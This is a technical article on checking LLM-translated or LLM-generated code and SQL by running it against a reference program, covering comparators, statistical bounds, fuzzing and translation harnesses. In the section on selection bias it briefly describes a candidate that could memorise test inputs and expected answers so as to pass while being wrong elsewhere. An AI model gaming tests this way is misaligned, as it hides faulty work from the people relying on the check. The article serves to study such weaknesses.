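# Checking LLM-generated code and queries by running them against a reference, and where the check fails

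## How a program is checked by running it against a reference

People use large language models to rewrite working software, for example to translate a Fortran simulation into Python, tidy an old module or speed up a slow routine. The new version may compile, run and look right but behave slightly differently from the original. Such a change is called *semantic drift*, and a common way to look for it is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This procedure is called an *execution-based equivalence check*. The trusted original is the *reference program*, and the model-written version is the *candidate*. People also use the same check to grade model-written database queries and to provide a training signal for models that write code.

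Comparing the text of the two programs can't replace running them, because changing one character can change the result, and two programs with almost no lines in common can behave identically.

### What counts as the same behaviour

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest definition of functional equivalence, which is that two programs produce exactly the same output for any given input. This is the right idea, but anyone building a check on it must first decide whether a line in a log file counts as output, whether a difference in the twelfth decimal place matters, and whether to consider inputs that no user would ever supply.

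Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, settle such questions before any program runs. They fix the permitted inputs, the behaviour that a caller can observe, the assumptions about everything outside the program (files, clocks, databases, libraries) and a limit on time and resources. Reference and candidate are then equivalent if, for every permitted input x,

observed(reference, x) = observed(candidate, x)

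The order matters. If the terms stayed open, anyone embarrassed by a mismatch could declare afterwards that the input did not count.

A check's *observation boundary* is the set of things it records. This can include the return value, any error, changes to the arguments, writes to files, and whether the program finishes. Anything outside the boundary can change without affecting the verdict. Kachroo and colleagues found an example in a model-written patch to Django, a Python web framework. The human patch called a function that clears a cache, while the model's patch called the same function but cleared the cache only for the default database alias. Both versions return None, Python's empty value, so a check that records only return values would pass the model's patch.

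The *comparator* is the rule for judging whether two recorded results count as the same. It may require exact equality, allow a small tolerance for decimals, or ignore the order of items in a collection when that order doesn't matter.

No algorithm can determine, for all pairs of programs, whether the two agree on every permitted input. Running two programs can show that they do only when there are few enough permitted inputs to try them all. A check normally shows only that the programs agree on the inputs tried.

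### The check, step by step

The two programs must not change each other's data. A Fortran routine can overwrite the array it receives, so a Python candidate that then received the same array would start from different data. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for translating scientific Fortran into Python, therefore builds one input and gives each program its own copy. Programs that write to disk also need separate directories, and those that write to a database each need a fresh copy of it.

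The next step is to choose the inputs, which largely determine which errors the check can catch. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) presents TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. The researchers gave each function ten random inputs of the right types. Purely random values would have been a poor choice because one function, for example, takes a number as a string and decides whether 13 divides it. Random letters could produce "false" every time, so a candidate that always returned "false" would pass. The researchers alternated between letters, digits, and strings of zeros and ones, and they inspected by hand any function that gave the same output on all ten inputs.

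*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) lists command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables among the inputs that testers forget. McKeeman's first test with generated flags exposed a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

Next, the harness (the script that drives the check) runs both programs under a time limit and records whatever the observation boundary includes. ForTress records each procedure's arguments on entry and exit, returned values, shared state, generated files, and the values that determine which branch is taken. This lets it catch a difference in the middle of a computation that a later step cancels out. It also reports routines that no input reached as uncovered rather than passing.

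Before comparing results, the harness converts them into a common form, because Java and Python represent a list differently. The comparator then often applies a different rule to each type. Lachaux and colleagues tested integers and strings for equality and decimals for closeness relative to their size. For functions that return nothing but alter their arguments, they compared the altered arguments. They removed functions that mainly print or write to a file, because their comparison did not cover that output. Dai and colleagues compare decimals either bit for bit or within a few units in the last stored digit. To get bit-for-bit agreement, their translator turns a squared term into an explicit multiplication, because Python's power operator may round differently from the compiled Fortran code.

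Running the reference against itself is an easy way to find some faults in a harness. Lachaux and colleagues did this by putting the reference in the candidate's place, and they kept only the scripts that gave a perfect score in under ten seconds.

When the results differ, the input responsible is called a *counterexample*, and it is worth keeping to help fix the fault. McKeeman cut each one down to the shortest version that still showed the difference, because shorter ones are easier to debug. The model itself may now do the fixing. *IRONPROOF* (2026), a COBOL-to-Python translator, prompts the model for a fix and includes each wrong output variable, the input values that expose the difference, the original COBOL and the faulty Python. IRONPROOF finds its counterexamples with a logic solver, but a harness that found one by running the programs could use the same prompt.

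### An example: minus seven divided by two

Whole-number division in C and Python's whole-number operator, //, both give 3 for 7 divided by 2, but they differ for −7 divided by 2, which is exactly −3.5. C discards the fraction, which rounds the result towards zero to −3, while Python rounds down to −4.

Both rules are deliberate. In *PEP 238*, the proposal that introduced Python's // operator, Zadka and van Rossum (2001) defined it as the floor of the quotient and warned that int(), which rounds towards zero, gives different answers for negative numbers. Gwyn (1996) explains in *Specify truncation for signed integer division* that the 1989 C standard let each compiler choose the direction when an operand was negative, and that the standards committee then agreed to require truncation towards zero, as Fortran did. IBM's compiler manual page *Division operator /* gives the same rule.

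In C++, which shares C's rule for integer division, a function that averages two integers returns (a + b) / 2. The natural Python translation returns (a + b) // 2.

| a | b | a + b | C++ reference | Python candidate | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | match |
| −4 | −4 | −8 | −4 | −4 | match |
| −3 | −4 | −7 | −3 | −4 | mismatch |
| −5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | mismatch |

The two functions agree on non-negative inputs, so a suite of such tests passes whether it has ten tests or ten million. They differ exactly when the sum is negative and odd. If a and b are each drawn at random from −100 to 100, the functions differ on about one pair in four, so a tester who thinks to include negative numbers will probably find the fault within a few tries.

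Lachaux and colleagues print this pair of functions as an example of a correct translation. It is correct for inputs that are never negative, such as people's ages, but can be wrong for inputs that may be negative, such as winter temperatures. Writing int((a + b) / 2) in Python would match the C++ behaviour for ordinary C++ integers. The same kind of expression is a bug when the task requires rounding down. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) lists an example among the faults in model-written Python, where the task needed −3 // 2, which is −2, and the program used int(−3 / 2), which is −1. The remainder operator also differs between languages, as Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*. Its result takes the sign of the divisor in Python and of the dividend in C and Java, so −7 % 2 is 1 in Python and −1 in the other two.

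If negative numbers are permitted, either mismatch in the table shows that the functions are not equivalent, and anyone can rerun the input to confirm it. The matches don't prove equivalence, however many there are, because the functions may still differ on an untested input.

Kachroo and colleagues audited EquiBench, a collection of program pairs with published labels, by running the programs. If a pair was labeled equivalent, one input that produced different outputs was enough to overturn the label. If a pair was labeled different and no input reproduced the difference, they kept the label, because a failed search doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent. They overturned 216 of 1,200 labels. In one of the pairs, both programs add up the first n decimal digits of a fraction. The first does long division, while the second converts the fraction to a floating-point number and reads off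 the digits. For the first sixteen decimal digits of 10/3, the correct sum is 48, since every digit is 3. The second program gives 50 because its last digit is 5. The two programs agree on this fraction for fifteen digits or fewer.

### False passes and false alarms

A *false pass* occurs when the check accepts a candidate that differs from the reference in a way that matters. The inputs may never trigger the difference, the observation boundary may exclude it, or the comparator may be too loose. A comparator that tolerated a difference of one would pass the averaging function on every row of the table.

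Dai and colleagues give an example from working scientific code. Fortran's ANINT rounds halves away from zero, while np.round, from the Python library NumPy, rounds them to the nearest even number. Both round 2.25 and 1.5 to 2, so testing those values would not reveal the difference, but at 2.5 Fortran gives 3 and NumPy gives 2. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a package for modelling materials, replacing ANINT with np.round changed three components of a result from −4 to 4. Better models make this mistake less often, but they still make it often. On 50 snippets that use ANINT or a related function, with six attempts at each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 on average and the newer Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5.

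Kachroo and colleagues also looked at model-written fixes for reported bugs in real projects. Of 331 fixes that had passed all their tests, 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input. These 94 are not necessarily all false passes, because a fix may do something extra that the human one did not, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether that is a problem.

The opposite error, a *false alarm*, occurs when the check rejects a candidate that matches the reference or differs from it only in ways that do not matter. McKeeman met this problem when comparing C compilers, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. He also wanted to ignore rounding differences, so he had his test programs print only a few significant digits of each decimal, an early form of tolerance.

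False alarms can also come from how the programs are compiled and run. Rabbi and colleagues ran 6,164 translations and manually inspected 150 of the roughly 600 GPT-4o translations that failed. Some C programs had failed only because the compile command omitted a flag that links the mathematics library, and some Python programs had exceeded time limits set for faster C++ code. The researchers attributed a failure to the evaluation only if the unchanged translation passed once they had corrected the settings. The models in the study are now old, but a missing linker flag would make a correct translation fail whichever model wrote it.

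Loosening the comparator reduces false alarms but allows more false passes, and tightening it does the reverse, so its strictness has to depend on what the program is for.

### Where the reference comes from

In code translation, the reference is the original program, and the harness has to convert each input from the original language to the new one. Lachaux and colleagues took the parameter types from the Java version and assumed that the Python version had the same parameters in the same order. When that assumption was wrong, the script failed its self-test and they discarded it.

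Refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does, is simpler to check because both versions are usually in the same language. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes the practice at Google of running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results. Optimised code can be checked in the same way, but a faster program may add numbers in a different order, so its results may differ in the last digits.

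In all of these settings, the reference's behavior counts as correct, bugs included, so a candidate that fixes an old bug fails the check. The owner often wants this, since other systems may depend on the bug.

For SQL, a language for querying databases, the reference is a *gold query*, which a person wrote to answer a question posed in ordinary language. The harness runs the gold query and the model's query on a test database and compares the rows they return. *Execution accuracy* is the share of generated queries whose results match. The database serves as the test input, and most benchmarks supply very few databases. A gold query is also a less reliable reference than a program that has run for years, because it records one person's reading of the question. If that reading is wrong, a model that makes the same mistake passes.

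Code written from a description has no reference to check it against. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour on a given input is the behaviour wanted. Benchmarks address this by supplying either a list of inputs with expected answers or a sample solution that serves as the reference. A sample solution lets a tester generate as many new inputs as needed, but where the description leaves a choice open, a correct candidate may differ from the sample.

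### Origins

McKeeman gave *differential testing* its standard account in 1998, based on work on compilers at Digital. He fed the same machine-generated program to several C compilers and treated any disagreement as a possible bug, so he didn't have to work out the right answer to millions of tests. He also saw a use for the method when "old software is being retired in favor of a new implementation". By 2017, researchers were grading model-written SQL by running it. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model with rewards from running its queries. The model reached 59.4% execution accuracy, but only 48.3% of its queries had the right logical form. *SQLNet* (2017) offered a reason for such gaps: a query that lacks a condition can still return the right result if the data in the table happen to allow it. For translated code, Lachaux and colleagues introduced "computational accuracy"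 in 2020, the share of translations that give the same outputs as the reference on the same inputs. Earlier studies had mostly scored the overlap in wording. When their model, TransCoder, translated C++ to Java, only 3.1% of its translations matched the reference text exactly, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. HumanEval and MBPP, two 2021 benchmarks of short functions written from descriptions, also grade by running tests. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) used automatically generated tests to choose which translations to train the next model on, so a wrong translation that passed its tests could now end up in the training data.

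## Theory of what a finite number of matching runs can show

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs behave like a particular reference program and others don't, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

No tool can always determine whether a candidate program is equivalent to a reference that squares a number. For any program A and input i, one can write a candidate that runs A on i, discards the result and then returns the square of its own input. This candidate squares numbers correctly if A finishes on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. Such a tool could therefore determine whether A finishes on i, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

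The theorem still allows tools that settle many pairs of programs and give up on the rest, as proof tools do. If both programs always finish, running them on one input after another will eventually reveal a mismatch if one exists. But however many inputs have matched, a tester can't tell from those matches alone whether a later input will produce a mismatch.

Exhaustive testing is possible in principle when inputs have a fixed size. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would finish in under five seconds. The averaging function in the earlier example takes two integers, and if each has 32 bits, the same computer would need about 585 years to test every pair.

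### When a few runs are enough

A few matching runs can prove that two programs are equivalent if the tester already knows enough about both. Suppose each program uses exact arithmetic to compute a polynomial in one variable of degree at most d. If their outputs match on d + 1 different inputs, they match on every input, because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree on no more than d inputs.

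Some database queries have a similar shortcut. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 that equivalence is decidable for *conjunctive queries* under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows. A conjunctive query joins tables and filters rows using only equality conditions connected by AND, with no OR, NOT, counting or sums. No algorithm decides equivalence for SQL in general, so *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses bounded equivalence verification, in which a solver searches for a counterexample among all databases whose tables have at most K rows.

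For two such queries, two test databases are enough. The tester takes one query, replaces each of its variables with a made-up value, and stores only the rows that the query needs to return a result. The other query must return the same result on that database. The tester then swaps the queries and repeats the test. If both tests succeed, the queries return the same rows on every database.

For example, take a table that lists students and their courses. One query selects every student with a course. The other joins the table to itself on student and selects every student with two courses, which may be the same. The first query's database has only the row (Ann, Latin), and the second query returns Ann on it by using the row twice. The second query's database has the rows (Ann, Latin) and (Ann, Greek), and the first query returns Ann there too, so the queries are equivalent. They are not equivalent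 if duplicates count, as they do in SQL unless the query removes them. On the two-row database, the first query would then return Ann twice and the second would return her four times.

### The 3/n bound

Testers rarely know that much about a model-written program, but they can still bound how often it goes wrong. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a distribution D, and reference and candidate match on all of them. Let p be the mismatch rate, which is the chance that an input drawn from D gives different results. One input matches with probability 1 − p, so all n match with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a perfect run would happen only one time in twenty:

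(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Matching runs, n | Highest mismatch rate at 95% confidence | Mismatches in a million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Lachaux and colleagues used ten random inputs. If those inputs came from the range −100 to 100, the averaging function that rounds incorrectly would pass about 6% of the time.

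The 95% means that a candidate with a mismatch rate above the bound would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the candidate is equivalent. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers ran the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands.

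Live traffic can make the bound much lower. Böhme (2019), in *MCPA*, calculates that if none of the 86.4 billion requests Netflix handled in a day exposed a given fault, the chance of a request exposing it would be below 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹, with 99% confidence.

### What the bound leaves out

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that the international safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this bound. The test inputs must follow the same distribution as real use, the runs must be independent, and the tester must have an adequate way to detect failures. In an execution-based equivalence check, detection depends on the observation boundary and the comparator. If the check compares only return values, a million matches give no bound on differences in the files the programs write.

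Programs that keep state break the independence condition. If a service fills a cache as it runs, the result of one request may depend on the requests before it, so a thousand requests to the same running copy are not a thousand independent tests. A thousand slight variations on one hand-written input are not independent tests either.

A change in the mix of inputs can greatly weaken the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes of input. One class made up 0.2% of expected use, so it received only six tests. If real use matches the tests, the 95% bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If that class grows to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4%, because six failure-free tests are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. Another 300 failure-free tests of that class would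 bring the bound down to about 0.2%. If a class has no tests at all, such as negative temperatures when every test input was a person's age, the matches provide no information about it.

The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the candidate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidates, each wrong on 0.5% of inputs, and a harness runs them all on the same 1,000 inputs. Each candidate has less than a 1% chance of passing, but on average about seven will pass, and the harness will pick one of those. Böhme gives a correction from learning theory that replaces ln(1/0.05)/n with ln(H/0.05)/n for a choice among H candidates. Choosing from 1,000 therefore raises the bound from 3/n to 9.9/n.

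That correction requires the list of candidates to be fixed before testing. In a repair loop, the model is given the inputs that failed and writes a new version to suit them, so H would have to include every program it might have written. At the extreme, a candidate could store the test inputs with their expected answers and pass every time, while being wrong on all other inputs. The simplest remedy is to stop changing the candidate and then test it on inputs that neither the model nor the harness has used.

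Random tests can miss a rare branch even when the 3/n bound is correct. Suppose the reference treats one 32-bit customer number specially and the candidate doesn't. A uniformly random 32-bit number equals that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a million runs have about a 0.02% chance of reaching the branch, and an even chance would take roughly 3 billion runs. The 3/n bound holds here because the mismatch rate under uniform inputs is tiny, but if this customer places an order every day, the mismatch would occur every day.

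In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) cites the computer scientist John Rushby's point that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave because its behaviour is continuous, while software can change abruptly from one input to the next. Böhme accepts that anyone can construct a program with an almost unreachable branch, but replies that typical programs aren't like that and that statistical estimates have worked well on real ones. This reply is fair for accidental faults, but weaker when someone has hidden a branch on purpose or is searching for one to exploit. *Statistical Reasoning About Programs* (Böhme, 2022) lists improbable and adversarial behaviour among the open problems of the statistical approach.

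A mismatch rate also counts a difference in the last decimal place the same as a difference of a million pounds. Larger differences may remain after a differential fuzzing run has found one, and *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) notes that differential fuzzing gives no guarantee about the worst case.

### Coverage and mutation testing

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. *Branch coverage* is the share of its branches, such as the two outcomes of an "if", that the tests take. These measures are useful mainly for showing what the tests miss, since a test suite can't find a fault in a line it never runs. Higher coverage also tends to go with more bugs found. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work that found a strong positive correlation between the two in fuzzing.

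Full coverage does not imply equivalence. The averaging function has one line and no branches, so a single test with the inputs 3 and 4 covers 100% of both versions and misses the rounding fault. Coverage tools normally count a line as covered after one execution, which is very weak evidence that the line is correct. Bishop and Povyakalo extend their bound to parts of a program. By the same arithmetic, a line that has run correctly once could still fail on up to 95% of its executions, at 95% confidence.

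Covering every line of the candidate does not reveal code that is missing from it. If the reference returns zero for closed accounts and the candidate has no such rule, tests on open accounts alone may cover the whole candidate. Coverage of the reference would show that the rule was untested, so a tester should measure both. Even then, the tests may take every branch without trying the combination that fails. A function with ten independent "if" statements has 1,024 combinations of outcomes, but two well-chosen tests can take every branch.

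*Mutation testing* measures how well the test inputs detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the reference, each with one small change, such as < in place of <= or minus in place of plus. It then runs each altered copy, called a *mutant*, on the test inputs. If a mutant's result differs from the reference's on any input, the tests have "killed" it. A mutant of the averaging function that rounds down instead of towards zero would survive any number of non-negative inputs, and a tester who investigated would find that the suite lacks negative ones.

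The method depends on the planted faults resembling real ones. A tool that only swaps plus and minus signs would never create the rounding mutant, and a weak test suite could kill every mutant the tool did create. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original, so no input can kill them. No algorithm can distinguish these in every case from mutants the tests merely missed, because that would require solving the equivalence problem.

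### Estimating behaviour that no test has reached

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate how much of a program's behaviour fuzzing has not yet exercised. An ecologist who samples insects in a forest and finds many species only once should expect to find more new ones. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its path through the program corresponds to the species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of paths taken exactly once in n runs.

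Böhme tested the estimate on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate had dropped below one in a million. For an equivalence check, a tester could define a species as a path together with its verdict, match or mismatch. The first mismatch would then be a new species, so the chance of finding any new species would be an upper limit on the chance of finding a mismatch. Unlike a coverage percentage alone, this limit gives the tester a reason to continue or stop.

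Estimates of the remaining risk can be too high or too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that choose new inputs based on what earlier inputs reached. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs, and the standard estimates are far too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop when the target required a run orders of magnitude longer.

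When the inputs are independent, the usual estimate of residual risk can be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, attribute this to single runs that reach many new pieces of code. In their example, one run reaches 23 pieces, and the formula gives a "probability" of 23. They count the runs that reach code seen only once, rather than the pieces of that code, which reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value.

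Others doubt that the ecological analogy holds. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that capture-and-recapture statistics, as used to count fish in a lake, need independent captures, and program outputs aren't independent. It adds that it isn't always clear whether two crashes have the same cause. Even long fuzzing can also leave bugs undiscovered. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes Exiv2, an image metadata library in which researchers were still finding new vulnerabilities after more than three years of continuous fuzzing.

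Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, as Böhme acknowledges. A fuzzer that never produced negative numbers would soon stop finding new behavior in the averaging function, and the estimate would then show almost no remaining risk.

### The oracle problem and shared mistakes

For code written from a description, no number of matching runs solves the test oracle problem. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if checking its output is too difficult in practice. One example is a program written to calculate an unknown answer. She discussed writing a second program independently to the same specification and comparing the two. She called the second program a *pseudo-oracle* because it may also be wrong.

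A pseudo-oracle is most convincing if the two programs fail independently. If they do, and each is wrong on 1% of inputs, both will be wrong on only 0.01%. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with a separate reference program's.

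The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, a rate too low for 200 clean tests to rule out. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Several programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when made to a limited number of digits, as the specification required.

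Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to fail on the same hard ones. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. For two programs written separately,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero, and joint failures occur at the rate independence predicts, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2% of inputs, and no program fails on the other 98%. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average, but two programs fail together on 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Comparing their outputs exposes a joint failure only if the two wrong answers differ, which is impossible when the output is yes or no.

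The same difficulty arises when people compare several programs that a language model has written for one task. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, work out what disagreement between them proves. If two programs give different results on an input, at least one is wrong, so the chance of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their chances of error. For two programs drawn independently from the same model,

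chance of disagreement ≤ 2 × chance of error

If each input has only one correct output, disagreement on 10% of inputs therefore means that the model's programs are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. The inequality puts no upper limit on the error. If a model always translated C++ division as Python's //, its versions of the averaging function would agree perfectly and all have the rounding fault.

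Accepting the most common answer among several samples gives no protection against a mistake that the samples share, and drawing more samples from the same model can't remove it. If one model writes both the code and the expected results, a mistake that appears in both will also go undetected. A second model or a human-written reference may help. But the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written by different people at two universities, and they still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

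## Controlled experiments on translated and refactored code

When the reference is a working program, the remaining difficulties are practical. The harness has to give the same input to programs in two languages and find inputs on which they behave differently, and the tester has to decide how to count a crash or an error message.

### A harness for C and Rust

Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory errors that cause security holes in C, so many organisations want to move C code to Rust. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) presents a C-to-Rust translator that checks its own output by differential fuzzing. The translator first prompts a model to translate a C file and keep every name unchanged, which helps the fuzzing harness find the function later. It then compiles the Rust, runs a tool that flags suspicious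 code, and sends any error messages back to the model.

Once the Rust compiles, the system generates a harness, a small C program, based on the C function's parameters, return type and global variables. The inputs come from libFuzzer, a fuzzer included with the Clang compiler. LibFuzzer supplies only raw bytes, so the harness has to split them into typed values. For the averaging function, it could read the first four bytes as a and the next four as b. On an ordinary PC, the bytes FD FF FF FF FC FF FF FF would then become −3 and −4.

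The harness passes these values to the C function directly. It calls the Rust function through the *foreign function interface*, which lets code in one language call compiled code in another. For this call, it converts the types on the way in and out. The C function returns −3. If the Rust version halved the sum by shifting its bits one place to the right, which rounds down, it would return −4. The fuzzer would then stop, and the system would send the model this counterexample under the words "You made the following mistakes". The model gets up to five attempts.

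A crash also stops the fuzzer, but the system treats it as a translation fault only if the Rust crashes and the C does not. If both crash, fuzzing resumes.

Weiss and colleagues tried the system on 50 C files containing 76 functions. Thirty of the files were internal automotive code, which the models had probably not seen in training. The researchers reported the chance that at least one of five complete runs would succeed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and no feedback, that chance was 88% for compiling and 69% for also passing the fuzzer. One round of feedback raised these figures to 98% and 78%, and further rounds only to 100% and 79%. So about a fifth of the time, the system could produce Rust that compiled but none that also passed the fuzzer. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but the first round of feedback also helped the newer GPT-5 mini.

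### When the time runs out

If the fuzzer finds no counterexample within a fixed time, the system counts the translation as a success. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proof, but they consider it strong evidence because the functions are small.

The rule assumes that the harness can build every kind of input that matters and that the fuzzer had time to reach the important ones. But a time limit doesn't fix the number of inputs tested. In one minute, a function that takes a microsecond can run about 60 million times and one that takes a millisecond only 60,000, yet both get the same verdict. Coverage also doesn't steer the fuzzer towards the negative odd sums that expose the averaging fault, because the averaging function has no branches.

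The researchers also used the fuzzer's result to choose which candidate to accept. With three models, 20 runs per model and up to five attempts per run, a single file could have 300 candidates, and the researchers counted 46 of the 50 files as translated by at least one run. The 3/n bound therefore doesn't apply without correcting for this selection. Few projects test the accepted version again on new inputs. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 translators, 25 of which run test inputs in their repair loops. Only six of those 25 have reported results on inputs that the loop had not used.

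The rule about crashes can also cause false alarms. The C standard does not define what happens when the sum of two signed integers is too large to store. In practice the sum usually wraps around without warning, whereas a Rust program built with overflow checks stops with an error. If a and b are uniformly random 32-bit integers, their sum overflows about a quarter of the time, so a faithful translation of the averaging function could fail almost at once.

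Hassnain dealt with this problem by counting a difference only where the C program's behaviour was defined. The program had to run cleanly under tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations. It also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels and with characters treated as either signed or unsigned numbers, a choice C leaves to the compiler.

### Matching types, errors and state

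Even small integers need care in translation, because C widens them before doing arithmetic and Rust does not. Hassnain describes a C function that packs four bytes into one 32-bit number by shifting the second byte left by 8 places, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. The model's Rust version shifted each byte while it was still 8 bits wide, using an operation that leaves an 8-bit value unchanged when the shift is 8, 16 or 24 places. It therefore added the bytes, and 24, 211, 56 and 46 gave 337 instead of 775,475,992. The translator, FLOURINE, had caught the error with its differential fuzzer and rejected this version, but FLOURINE's released files included it as a success.

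Translations can also mishandle missing values. In Go, a list can be nil, meaning there is no list, while an ordinary Rust list can be empty but not absent. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from banking software. The Go function tested whether a list existed. The model declared an ordinary Rust list, for which that test has no equivalent, and instead wrote a check that every number in the list was non-zero. The researchers' translator, Oxidizer, catches such errors early by recording values from the running Go program and checking that each one can be converted to the new Rust type. Nil can't be converted to an ordinary Rust list, so Oxidizer prompts the model for another type.

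Hassnain found the same loss in a C library that reads comma-separated files. With one option set, the library reports an empty field as a null pointer and a quoted empty field as an empty string. The model's Rust version used a type that cannot be null, so a caller could no longer tell a,,b from a,"",b. The library reports each field by calling a function that the user supplies. The translator's own check replaced such calls with stubs, so it could not have detected this difference on any input.

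Go functions usually return an error as an additional value, while Rust functions return either a result or an error. Zhang and colleagues translated Go's errors into one general Rust error type, from which a program can still recover the specific kind of error. A tester must then decide whether to count two errors as matching whenever both programs fail, or only when the kind and message are also the same.

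A translation may initialize state at a different time from the original. Go can set a global variable at start-up by calling any function, but Rust does not allow this, so Oxidizer tells the model to write Rust code that computes the value when the program first uses it. The two versions are equivalent only if nothing the function reads, such as a file or the clock, changes between start-up and first use.

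Running the code cannot settle some questions about pointers. One C function from a messaging library gives the caller its own copy of some text, while the Rust version gives the caller access to the original. Both return the same text. Human reviewers judged that a developer would not care about the difference, because Rust's rules prevent the caller from altering the original.

### Whole projects in small pieces

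Zhang and colleagues report that earlier systems had trouble with code longer than about 100 lines. Their system, Oxidizer, therefore splits a Go project into functions, type definitions and global variables, and translates each piece into Rust after the pieces it depends on. Before translating, it adds logging to every Go function and runs the project's unit tests to record each function's inputs, outputs and side effects. It then uses these recordings to test the Rust versions.

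When Oxidizer tests a Rust function, it replaces the other functions that function calls with stand-ins. A fault in one function then can't make another fail, so the model can focus its repairs on the faulty function. Oxidizer was tested on eight open-source projects, the largest with 9,700 lines and 780 functions. On average, 73% of the functions in a project passed, ranging from 63% to 86%.

The stand-ins hide faults that appear only when translated functions run together, and the recorded inputs include only what the project's tests exercised, so this result doesn't mean that 73% of a project works.

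In *MATCHFIXAGENT*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2025) re-examined 2,219 pairs of functions from Oxidizer and three other translation projects. Their system, MatchFixAgent, first prompts a model to compare each pair in six respects, including control flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs each test in both languages, so the system needs no program to convert values between them. Another agent judges whether the two functions are equivalent. MatchFixAgent has about 1,650 lines of code and handles six language pairs, while Oxidizer has about 19,000 lines and handles one.

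The earlier checks reached a verdict on 71.6% of the pairs, and MatchFixAgent on 99.2%. Where both had a verdict, they agreed on 72.8%. Two reviewers examined a sample of the disagreements and resolved 145, siding with MatchFixAgent in 88 (60.7%). The result depended heavily on the source of the pairs, with MatchFixAgent right in 84.1% of the sampled disagreements with Oxidizer but only 12.5% of those on a benchmark of larger projects with human-written Rust translations.

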